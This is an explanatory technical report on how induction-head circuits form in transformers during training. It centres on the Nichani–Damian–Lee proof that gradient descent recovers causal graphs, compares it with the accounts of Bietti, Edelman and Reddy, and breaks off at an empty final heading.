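# How induction heads form: the Nichani–Damian–Lee causal-structure result and other theories

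## What is an induction head, and what did the first evidence leave unexplained?

An induction head is a small circuit inside a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. Given a text of the form "… A B … A", the circuit finds the earlier A and predicts that B will come next again. Strictly, the name refers to the second of the circuit's two attention heads, but researchers also use it for the whole circuit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, first described the circuit in two-layer toy models. Three months later, an overlapping Anthropic team argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that such circuits might account for most of the ability of language models, including large ones, to make use of their prompts. Neither paper explained why training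 should produce the circuit.

### Transformers in brief

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vectors instead of replacing them, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a set of weights called the readout converts the vector at the current position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities.

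Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, all three of them vectors. The weight that position i places on position j, which may be i itself or any earlier position, depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The head then averages the values using these weights and writes the result to position i. Queries and keys determine where information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. An ordinary transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues called the models they analyzed "attention-only" because they left out the feed-forward networks.

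Circuits in such a network form through training rather than by design. The weights start as random numbers, and gradient descent adjusts them repeatedly over billions of tokens. Each step computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Some of the result is in-weights learning, which stores permanent associations such as "Obama" after "Barack". In-context learning means using information in the prompt to predict better, with no change to the weights.

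### The circuit on one short sequence

The sequence "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" has four tokens if we treat each word as one. The previous-token head, in the first layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity across. Each position then carries both its own token and its predecessor. In the matching layer, which comes next, the query at the last position encodes the current token, "Mrs", and the keys encode the copied predecessors.

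| Position | Token | Copied predecessor | Match with the current "Mrs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none | no |
| 2 | Dursley | Mrs | yes |
| 3 | met | Dursley | no |
| 4 | Mrs | met | no |

The head attends to position 2 and copies that position's own token, "Dursley". The readout then raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word.

An induction head differs from a plain attention head in its keys. In a plain head, the match between positions i and j has the form xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where the x's are token vectors and W is a matrix of weights. In an induction head, it is xᵢᵀ W xⱼ₋₁, with a W that gives a high score when the two tokens are the same. The score doesn't depend on which tokens they are, so the circuit also works on sequences of random tokens that don't appear in the training text. If the current token has occurred several times with different successors, the attention can spread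 over all the successors, and the prediction then approximates how often each one followed. A circuit that does this is called a statistical induction head.

Trained networks fit this description well but not perfectly. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. They measured how much of the increase in loss from deleting each head this reversed. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99%. For the matching head, a simple rule of exact matches recovered about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens added another 10%. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second way to build the circuit, in which an early head finds the previous occurrence of the current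 token and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

### Why one ordinary layer falls short

A head in the first layer scores a match between two tokens using only those tokens and their positions, so it can't take into account the token before the one it is scoring. Induction should continue "Mrs Dursley met Mr Potter, Mrs" with "Dursley" and "Mr Dursley met Mrs Potter, Mrs" with "Potter". But the two surnames are in the same positions in both sentences, so the ratio of a first-layer head's attention on "Dursley" to its attention on "Potter" is the same in both.

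Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models instead learn a table of word pairs and a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns such as "keep … in mind". These patterns are cruder than they look, because a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay".

In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) define the task as outputting the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. They prove that for a one-layer model to solve it, the product of the number of heads, the vector dimension and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length n. Two layers need only a constant number of heads and dimensions, and precision of order log n. In the proof, Alice holds a string of k bits and Bob wants one of them.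 They interleave their inputs into a sequence with a marker just before the bit Bob wants and the same marker at the end, so a model that solves the induction task outputs that bit. Since one attention layer only takes weighted sums over positions, Alice could send Bob her share of those sums in a message whose length is proportional to the product above. Bob can't be sure of getting his bit from a message shorter than k bits, so the product must grow with k. The result concerns what the weights can express, and doesn't show whether training finds weights that solve the task.

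### The 2022 study

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small ones had one to six layers, with and without feed-forward networks, and the others had 13 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Because the researchers could not reverse-engineer the circuit in the larger models, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's probability. To compute the prefix-matching score, which measures the first behaviour, they repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and recorded what share of a head's attention went to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

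Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference jumped early in training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The jump came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Later work, reviewed in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), has put the onset as early as 64 million. Prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window as the jump, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change. The one-layer models had no bump, no induction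 heads and hardly any gain in in-context learning.

On the opening of *Harry Potter*, for example, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after it had already appeared. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". An induction head should cause this error, because both earlier instances of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so the team intervened on the models. They changed the architecture so that each key was a trainable blend of the keys at the current and previous positions, which gives even a one-layer model the shifted key it otherwise lacks. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. The team also deleted heads one at a time from trained models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context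 learning, by their measure, came from the induction heads. The inference is straightforward in these models because their output is close to a sum of contributions from their heads.

For small attention-only models, the evidence is causal and strong. In small models with feed-forward networks, deleting induction heads still shows that they contribute to in-context learning, but the heads and the feed-forward parts interact, and Olsson and colleagues considered the result only suggestive of whether induction heads contribute most. They did no deletions in the large models. The evidence there was the timing of the phase change, seen through 14 or 15 snapshots per model, and a few examples, including a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the definition on random tokens and also matched words across English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged a rival explanation,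 that the phase change may be the point at which a network begins to combine heads across layers in general, and that induction heads may be just one of several mechanisms this makes possible.

### Function vector heads

Later work supports some of that caution. The term "in-context learning" more often refers to few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives worked examples ("France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:") and the model must continue the series. Copying can't produce the answer, "Cairo", because it doesn't appear in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task. To find function vector heads, they scrambled the example answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability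 of the right answer recovered.

Yin and Steinhardt found that, across 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy far more than removing induction heads. Few heads are of both kinds, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, which had skewed the results of earlier deletion studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. On the loss-based measure used in the 2022 study, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in all but the smaller models, though the gap shrank with scale. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the use of different measures.

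Induction heads might still matter as an early stage in the development of function vector heads. In the Pythia models, a public series with saved training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, have since trained a one-billion-parameter model without any loss on tokens that a repeated pair would predict, which were 31.7% of the total. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's, and it showed no phase change. Yet on few-shot tasks whose answers could not be copied from the prompt, it scored 22.1% against the normal model's 15.1%, and it acquired the ability at about the same time. This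 suggests that few-shot learning does not need the abrupt transition, but it does not rule out a role for a weak version of the circuit, because the model still had one strong prefix-matching head, compared with twelve in the normal model.

The balance also depends on how the network is built. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found that models that duplicate layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than conventional models do, for both few-shot tasks and later-token loss. A theory of how induction heads form therefore covers copying and the bump in the loss curve, but only part of what people mean by in-context learning.

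### What remained to explain

Even for copying, the 2022 study showed when the circuit appears and what it does, but not why gradient descent finds it. The circuit's two parts depend on each other. Copying the previous token doesn't help induction until a later head compares the copy with the current token, and that head has nothing useful to compare until the copy exists. Gradient descent takes small steps that lower the loss immediately, so it is not obvious why it would start to learn either part.

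Previous-token heads might form first because information about the previous token is also useful for other tasks, such as piecing together words that span several tokens. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. The best prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but it is consistent with an order in which copying previous-token information comes first and prefix matching develops from it. The original study had not established any order.

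The first evidence also did not explain why induction heads form so suddenly. Training changes a model in small steps, so we would expect them to form gradually. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings that would account for the jump, although in the small models it overlapped with the end of the period when the step size was still being raised.

The small models went through the same phase change on a second dataset made up only of books, so it is unclear which feature of text causes it. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, suggested in another comment on the paper that the phase change depends on how useful induction is on a given dataset. Testing that requires data with known statistics. The simplest candidate is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for each token depend only on the token before it. If every training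 sequence comes from a different chain, a table of word pairs stored in the weights won't help, so the model has to estimate from the sequence itself what tends to follow the current token, as a statistical induction head does. Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee proved in 2024 that gradient descent builds the induction head circuit in a simplified two-layer transformer trained on data of this kind.

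## How does gradient descent find the causal graph in the Nichani–Damian–Lee proof?

Each half of an induction head seems useless until the other half exists. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024), Nichani, Damian and Lee avoid this problem by initializing the matching layer with a very slight tendency to match equal tokens. They prove that training then makes each position in the first layer attend to the earlier position that its token depends on. When every token depends on the one before it, this produces an induction head.

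### The task

The training data are sequences of T tokens over an alphabet of S symbols. A hidden graph, the same for every sequence, gives each position at most one earlier position as its parent. Each sequence has its own transition matrix π, whose entry π(s′ | s) is the probability that a token is s′ if its parent is s. Positions without a parent, called roots, take their symbols from the long-run frequencies of π, written μ. The last token is drawn uniformly from the alphabet, and the model has to predict what would follow it under π.

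The model can store the fixed graph in its weights, but it has to estimate π from each sequence.

In the simplest graph, the chain, each position's parent is the previous position. The sequence is then a Markov chain, and the model needs a statistical induction head to estimate what follows the last token.

In another graph, position 2 depends on position 1, position 4 on position 3, and so on. The sequence reads x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), ..., with a different function f for each sequence. It ends with an input whose output the model must supply. Researchers often use prompts of this form to study in-context learning. A previous-token head is the wrong first layer here because it also copies each output to the unrelated input after it. If the last token had appeared earlier as an output, the model would then count that unrelated input as evidence. The first layer should copy the previous token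 only at even positions. The theorem covers only noisy versions of such functions, because it requires every transition to have at least a small probability.

### The model and its trained weights

An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to the same vector, so it is hard to tell which part of the vector carries which information. Nichani and colleagues use a disentangled transformer, which appends each output to the vector instead. Each token starts as two blocks, one for its symbol and one for its position, and each block is all zeros except for a single 1. With 10 symbols and 20 positions, the vector has 30 entries at first, 60 after a layer with one head, and 120 after two such layers. The idea comes from *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023), in which each part of a transformer writes to its own address.

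Nichani and colleagues prove that disentangled transformers can compute exactly the same functions as ordinary attention-only transformers with the same number of layers and heads. Gradient descent may still behave differently on the two, because they have different adjustable weights.

The researchers first trained all the weights of a two-layer disentangled model, with 10 symbols and sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all the weights stayed small, except in three blocks. In the first layer, the block that compares positions with each other became the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a large entry wherever the column's position is the parent of the row's position. In the second layer, the block that compares the last token with the copied tokens became a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives a high score only when the two symbols are the same. The readout also became the identity,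 so it passed on the symbols that the second layer attended to.

Across 20 random graphs, this time with three symbols, positions with a parent placed an average of 84% of their first-layer attention on it. The average first-layer attention in a more ordinary two-layer transformer with feed-forward networks also roughly matched the graph.

For the proof, Nichani and colleagues keep the pattern and leave only two tables of weights adjustable. A₁ scores positions against positions, and A₂ scores symbols against symbols.

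### Stage one: learning the graph

The first stage of training updates A₁, and the second updates A₂. At the start A₁ is zero, so each position copies an even mixture of itself and everything before it. A₂ starts as the identity times a tiny positive number β₀, so the last token attends almost equally to every position, and the model's prediction is roughly the frequency of each symbol in the sequence. But a position gets slightly more attention if the mixture it copied contains a lot of the last token's symbol.

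Suppose that position i now attends a little more to position j. Whenever the token at j is the same as the last token, the last token will attend slightly more to i, and the model will give slightly more probability to the symbol at i. This helps if that symbol follows the symbol at j more often than its overall frequency would suggest. Averaged over transition matrices and sequences, the benefit is

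g(i, j) = E[π(sᵢ | sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ)] − 1

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the symbols at the two positions. Apart from an error that shrinks as sequences get longer, gradient descent changes the score that i gives to j in proportion to

β₀ · a(i, j) · [g(i, j) − ḡ(i)]

where a(i, j) is the current attention and ḡ(i) is the average of g(i, ·) weighted by that attention. Positions with an above-average signal gain and the others lose. As attention shifts, the average rises, until the position with the largest signal has nearly all the attention.

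Training starts to build the first layer because the copying head gets a useful gradient even when the matching layer is very weak. A small improvement in what the head copies slightly improves the prediction. The gradient is proportional to β₀, so a smaller β₀ means slower learning.

It remains to show that the largest signal belongs to the parent. If j is the parent of i, the two symbols s and s′ occur together with probability μ(s)π(s′ | s), and the formula becomes

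g(i, j) = E[Σ μ(s) π(s′ | s)² / μ(s′)] − 1

with the sum taken over all pairs of symbols. This is exactly the χ² mutual information between the token and its parent, given π. For any two variables, χ² mutual information is the sum of P(y, z)² / (P(y)P(z)) over all pairs of values, minus 1. It is zero when the variables are independent and grows as they become more dependent.

For any other earlier position j, g(i, j) is at most the average of two mutual informations, one between i and its parent and the other between i and j. Nichani and colleagues then use the data processing inequality, which says that if W is connected to Z only through Y, W can't carry more information about Z than Y does. Every connection between token i and an earlier token runs through i's parent. Given the assumptions on π, i therefore shares less information with j than with its parent, so g(i, j) is smaller than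 the parent's signal. Roots are independent of all earlier tokens and get no signal, so their attention stays evenly spread.

Gradient descent's procedure closely resembles the Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968, which measures the mutual information between every pair of variables and builds the tree whose edges have the largest total. When the order of the variables is known, the algorithm can link each variable to the earlier one with which it shares the most information. Gradient descent makes the same choice for every position, though it isn't programmed to compute mutual information.

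The algorithm considers only earlier positions, but a token in this transformer can also attend to itself, and it shares more information with itself than with its parent. The data processing inequality doesn't solve this problem, so Nichani and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities, averaged over all the matrices in the training data, are uniform. This makes the signal for a token's own position exactly zero.

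### A two-symbol example

A small example shows why this assumption matters. It is this report's own calculation from the formula, not an example from the paper. The chain has two symbols. In half of the sequences, each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, and in the other half with probability 0.1. Both symbols are equally common overall, so μ is 0.5 for each.

In a sequence that tends to repeat, a token matches the one before it nine times out of ten. The ratio π/μ is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when they match and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when they differ. The average is 1.64, and subtracting 1 gives a signal of 0.64 for the position one step back. In a sequence that tends to alternate, the tokens differ nine times out of ten, and the ratio is 1.8 when they differ and 0.2 when they match, so the signal is again 0.64. For a token's own position, the ratio is always 1.8 in the first kind of sequence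 and always 0.2 in the second, so the signals are 0.8 and −0.8, which cancel.

| Positions back | Repeating sequences | Alternating sequences | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With the mixed data, attention settles on the previous token. At the fourth position, for instance, attention starts at 25% for each of the four options and the average signal is 0.26, so the scores for one and three steps back both rise at first. Once the average passes 0.41, the score for three steps back begins to fall.

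With only the repeating sequences, the strongest signal for each token would come from itself, so each token would come to attend to itself. The finished circuit would then predict that the last token repeats, which is right 90% of the time but involves no learning from the context.

The assumption is stricter than this example needs. Even if repeating sequences outnumbered alternating ones, gradient descent would still pick the position one step back as long as repeating sequences made up less than 90% of the data. But real text is far from uniform on average, and a language model can store regularities such as "Obama" after "Barack" in its weights. The proof doesn't cover this competition between in-weights and in-context learning.

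### Stage two and the guarantees

In the second stage, A₁ stays fixed and gradient descent adjusts A₂. Because the data are symmetric across symbols, only one number can change: β, the difference in score between a match, where a position's copied token is the same as the last token, and a mismatch. Among positions that have a parent, a match gets e^β times as much attention as a mismatch. The gradient on β is again close to a measure of dependence between tokens and their parents, and it is positive, so β keeps growing until it is of the order of the logarithm of the effective sequence length, T_eff. By then the last token attends almost only to matches.

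The effective length is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions with no children) in any one tree of the graph. For the chain and the pairs, it equals T. If every later token depended on the first, the effective length would be close to 1, because the sequence would show only what follows a single symbol.

The main theorem says that, after both stages, attention to each parent is within order 1/T of 100%, and that the loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the order of

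log T / T_eff^(cγ)

where c is a constant and γ measures how far the transition probabilities stay from zero and how much a token reveals about the next one. The bound shrinks extremely slowly. In the detailed proof the exponent comes to γ/24, and γ is less than 1, so halving the bound takes sequences more than 16 million times as long. The theorem therefore establishes that the method converges, but the experiments are a much better guide to how accurate it is on sequences of ordinary length.

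A second theorem covers transition matrices unlike those in the training data. If the graph stays the same and no transition is too rare, the trained model's predictions are close to the true probabilities for at least 99% of sequences, with an error that shrinks at the same slow rate. This is because the weights contain only the graph and a rule for matching, with no information about particular transitions.

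The loss hardly changes during the first stage, while the first layer learns the graph, because the predictions depend on A₁ only through the tiny β₀. Nearly all the improvement comes in the second stage. This could explain sudden improvements in training, but the explanation is weak because the researchers impose the two stages. The theorem doesn't show which layer would develop first if both could change at once.

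### How far the result reaches

"Causal structure" here means only the graph that generated the data. Causal discovery usually involves harder questions, such as which of two correlated variables affects the other and whether an unseen third affects both, which often require interventions to answer. In this task, the model sees every token and the token order determines the direction of every edge, so finding the strongest dependence is enough to recover the graph.

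The proof also relies on several simplifications. It uses the population loss, which removes sampling noise. It fixes the pattern of nonzero weights in advance, gives the matching layer its head start, and requires sequences that are long compared with the alphabet size. The experiments relax some of these conditions. In the single-parent runs, every weight of the disentangled model started at zero, including the matching layer's, and the same pattern still emerged. The head start may be unnecessary in practice, but the proof does not show how the matching layer begins to form without it. The length condition is less realistic for language, where vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens and many tokens in a text have no earlier occurrence to learn from.

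Shallow networks may also be unusually easy to interpret. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compares ways of recovering causal structure from trained transformers. Attention scores recovered it fairly well in one-layer models but poorly in deep ones. This fits earlier findings that repeated mixing across layers obscures the link between attention and the original tokens.

### Several parents, and graphs that change

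The theorem allows each token only one parent. For tokens with k parents, Nichani and colleagues give a construction with k heads in the first layer. Each head copies one parent, and the second layer attends to positions where all the copied parents match those of the token to be predicted. In experiments with two and three parents per token, the models learned this arrangement. They had to start from small random weights, because heads that start out identical get identical gradients and never specialise. Nichani and colleagues left open the difficult problem of analysing how the heads divide up the parents.

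Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove convergence for chains in which each token depends on several earlier ones at fixed distances. Their model has a feed-forward part between the two attention layers, with an adjustable weight for each small set of distances. They also train in stages. First the feed-forward part settles on one set of distances, at an exponential rate. Then each of the relevant heads concentrates on one distance in the set, at a polynomial rate. Finally the matching becomes sharper, at a logarithmic rate. Because these rates differ, Chen and colleagues expect the stages to separate even when the whole model trains at once, and they observe this in simulations.

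Gradient descent selects the set that maximises a modified χ² mutual information with a penalty for size, which is not always the full set of parents. The penalty arises because exact matches on a longer history are rarer, which leaves fewer examples to average. When all histories are equally common and there are d symbols, adding a parent increases the modified information only if it multiplies the ordinary χ² information by more than d. With a single parent, the penalty makes no difference, and the result agrees with that of Nichani and colleagues.

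Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement that the last token be uniformly random. Their first layer can't attend to a token's own position, and they don't need to assume that transition probabilities average to uniform. But they prevent identical heads by hand, initializing each head to prefer a different distance, and their feed-forward part is a purpose-built polynomial rather than a standard network. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) instead uses a separate measure of dependence for each head and works with gradients estimated from samples.

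All these results assume that one graph holds for every sequence, but in language, which earlier word matters depends on the context. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reverses the original task by keeping the transition matrix fixed and varying the distance back to the parent between sequences. The model can store the transitions in its weights but has to infer the distance from the prompt.

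D'Angelo and colleagues construct a three-layer transformer that does this. At each position, the first layer scores the possible distances by how probable they make the observed token. The second layer gathers these scores over the whole sequence, and the third attends to the token at the distance with the highest total. Trained three-layer models performed as well as the construction on sequences of 128 tokens, and their attention in the first and third layers was almost identical to the construction's. Two-layer models failed with every combination of heads the researchers tried, and adding layers beyond three brought no improvement.

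The theory behind this circuit is less complete. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the correct distance gets the highest expected score in special cases, such as a choice between two distances, and support the general claim with simulations. They do not prove that gradient descent finds the circuit.

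## How do the accounts of Bietti, Edelman and Reddy differ from it?

Nichani and colleagues start with part of the circuit in place, with a finished readout and a matching layer that slightly favours equal tokens. Three other studies from the same period assume less of the circuit and follow more of it as it forms. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, ask which weights a network has to learn first. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, study the plateau in the loss before the circuit forms. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, asks why the circuit appears suddenly and why some training data lead a network to memorise instead.

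| Account | Task | Model | Proved or observed | Chiefly explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | One hidden graph, new transition probabilities in each sequence | Two attention layers, readout fixed | Proof of convergence when the layers train in turn | How the first layer finds the right position |
| Bietti and colleagues | Ordinary character pairs, a few of which change in each sequence | Two layers, many weights frozen at random values | Experiments, and a calculation of three gradient steps | Which weights must come first |
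| Edelman and colleagues | A new Markov chain in each sequence | Two attention layers, and a simpler version for the theory | Experiments, and a calculation of two gradient steps | The plateau before the circuit |
| Reddy | Labelling an item from labelled examples | Two attention layers and a classifier | Experiments, and a simulated model with three weights | Sudden onset, and competition with memorising |

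### Weights as memories

Bietti and colleagues generate their training text from the character pairs in a small Shakespeare corpus with 65 characters. Most characters follow one another with their usual frequencies, but each sequence has a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, a given trigger is always followed by the same character, which is drawn anew for each sequence. The model can store the usual frequencies in its weights, but it has to get the trigger pairs from the prompt. From a trigger's second appearance onward, a one-layer transformer predicted the next character correctly about 55% of the time. A two-layer transformer reached 95% when the triggers varied between sequences and over 99% when they were the same in every sequence.

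With fixed triggers, however, the induction head worked mainly on the trigger characters. The matching layer therefore doesn't automatically learn to match every token with itself, and seems to learn this one token at a time.

To explain this, Bietti and colleagues treat each weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors. They represent tokens by random vectors with many entries. Any two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a single matrix can hold many pairs:

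W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

Multiplying W by uᵢ gives the vectors paired with uᵢ, weighted by the α's, plus a little noise from the other pairs. Gradient descent builds matrices of this form. In the simplest case, each step strengthens a pair in proportion to how much the model underestimates the probability of the pair's output after its input.

An induction head then needs three sets of pairs. The previous-token head links each position to the one before it, the matching layer links each trigger to its copied version, and the readout links each attended token to the same token as an output. A feed-forward layer can hold the usual character pairs.

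The researchers froze some of the weights for the first 300 training steps to see which set the network has to learn first. The two attention layers learned nothing while the readout was frozen. With both attention layers frozen, the readout still learned the right pairs, although the model's predictions remained poor. The matching layer also learned more easily with the previous-token head frozen than the previous-token head did with the matching layer frozen.

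The readout can learn this early because, when a trigger comes up again, the character that should follow it is certain to have appeared already, while other characters may not have. Even an average over the whole sequence therefore contains some information about the next character. Bietti and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps on the population loss can produce the circuit: one on the readout, one on the matching layer and one on the previous-token head. They choose the order of the steps, so the freezing experiment is better evidence that the order matters. Nichani and colleagues call the three-step argument heuristic and point out that it needs an alphabet much larger than the sequence length, whereas their own theorem needs a sequence much longer than the alphabet size.

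This account has the advantage of including the competition between information stored in the weights and information in the prompt, which the Nichani proof leaves out. When all the layers trained together, the model learned the usual character pairs quickly and the induction head more slowly. Using fewer triggers, or only rare ones, delayed the induction head further, probably because the readout then had fewer examples to learn from. Varying the triggers also delayed it, probably because the matching layer had more characters to store.

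The two groups later worked together on the memory view. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) shows that a shallow transformer can store facts by combining attention and feed-forward memories, and that the number of facts it can store is nearly proportional to its number of parameters. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) uses the same task to study how the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how a model learns facts.

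### A detour through single-token counts

Edelman and colleagues use essentially the task that Nichani and colleagues get when their graph is a chain, mostly with two or three symbols. Because they know how each sequence was generated, they can compare the model's predictions throughout training with those of simple strategies. A two-layer transformer first gave every symbol the same probability. The loss then fell quickly as the model began to predict each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the sequence. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply again, and the model then predicted each symbol according to how often it had followed the current one. In one-layer models, this second drop never happened. When each symbol depended on the previous two, a model with three heads per layer went through four stages, and in the last it used counts of triples.

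To test whether the plateau helps or delays the circuit's formation, the researchers trained models on chains where counting single tokens works no better than guessing uniformly. These models learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the simpler strategy of counting single tokens delays the circuit, though changing the chains may also have made pairs of tokens more informative.

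Their theoretical model suggests how the delay could arise. It uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the exponential formula that turns scores into attention weights. The model has one weight for each distance back and a table that scores every symbol against every other. Within each set, all the weights start out equal. For two symbols, Edelman and colleagues calculate that the first gradient step raises the table's entries for equal symbols about four times as much as those for unequal ones, which is the right direction. But among the distance weights, the same step favours the current token most and more distant tokens progressively less. The weight for one step back overtakes the others only in the second step, when the table already scores matches above mismatches.

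A table with equal entries, combined with attention to the current token, gives exactly the single-token count. So if the table changes slowly, the first step moves the model towards that strategy. In simulations, however, the simplified model spends little or no time using it. The calculation therefore gives a plausible cause for the plateau in real transformers but doesn't reproduce the plateau.

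The second step also strengthens the weights for three steps back, five steps back and other odd distances. The two-symbol example in the previous section shows the same bias. There, λ is 0.8 for a chain that tends to repeat and −0.8 for one that tends to alternate, and the signal from d steps back is the average of λ^(d+1). At odd distances the power is even, so both kinds of chain contribute positively, while at even distances their contributions cancel. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in real transformers shortly before the second drop in the loss. Since the finished circuit doesn't need the bias, finding it is good evidence that their calculation captures something about how gradient descent forms the circuit.

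### Memorising or reading the prompt

In Reddy's experiments, a network receives eight items, each followed by its label, and must label a ninth. The items are noisy examples of a fixed set of classes, which share 32 labels. In the standard version, at least one of the eight items belongs to the same class as the ninth. The network can either memorise the label of every class or find the matching item in the prompt and copy the label that follows it, as an induction head does. Tests without a matching item measure memorisation, and tests with new classes measure copying from the prompt.

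Reddy's task simplifies one from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022), which found that in-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of classes. Reddy obtained the same main effects with two attention layers and a small classifier. More classes make memorising slower, while greater burstiness, meaning more examples of the relevant class in the prompt, makes it easier to learn to use the prompt. Whichever solution the network learns first removes most of the loss, which leaves little gradient for learning the other.

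Memorisation and in-context learning can both develop if a few classes are very common and many are rare, roughly as words are in language. The network then memorises the common classes and uses the prompt for the rest. However, the small network always ended up memorising if some of the training sequences weren't bursty, whereas Chan and colleagues obtained in-context learning in the larger network with 90% bursty sequences.

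Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that networks turn to the prompt when memorising is too slow, rather than when they run out of room to memorise, at least in a one-layer version of the task in which each item and its label share a token. Their network switched from memorising to using the prompt when there were around 10,000 item–label pairs to memorise. In their analysis, one part of the network memorises, another matches items in the prompt, and their outputs are added together. As the memorising part reduces the loss, it shrinks the gradient on the matching part. Memorising more pairs takes longer, which gives matching time to develop. They add that capacity could be the limit in other architectures.

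### Three steps, each inside the next

To study timing, Reddy added sequences with new classes to the training data. Accuracy on new classes rose slowly, then jumped to 100%. During the slow phase, the network had learned to pick one of the eight labels in the prompt at random, which is better than guessing among all 32. When accuracy jumped, attention to the previous token appeared in the first layer and attention to the correct label appeared in the second.

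Reddy reproduces this with a model that has only three weights: p for the previous-token head, m for the matching layer and r for the readout. If there are N pairs in the prompt, the attention score of the correct label is

y = m · eᵖ / (eᵖ + N)

and its advantage over the other labels in the prompt is

z = r · (eʸ − 1) / (eʸ + 2N)

All three weights start at zero. While m is zero, y is zero whatever the value of p, so the previous-token head gets no gradient. While r is zero, z is zero whatever the values of m and p, so the matching layer gets no gradient either. Only r can reduce the loss by itself, because it also favours the eight labels in the prompt over the 24 that are absent. Once r has grown, m starts to grow, and then p. Each weight now increases the gradient on the others, so the loss falls steeply after a long period of slow decline.

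If the slow phase sets up the jump, removing it should disrupt learning. Reddy removed it by using only eight labels and including all of them in every prompt, so picking a label at random from the prompt was no better than guessing. Only two of six runs then found the in-context solution, and the rest settled on a worse one. The three-weight model behaves the same way, but it is a plausible sketch rather than a derivation, since Reddy chose its form by hand and left out the randomness of training.

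### Which part comes first?

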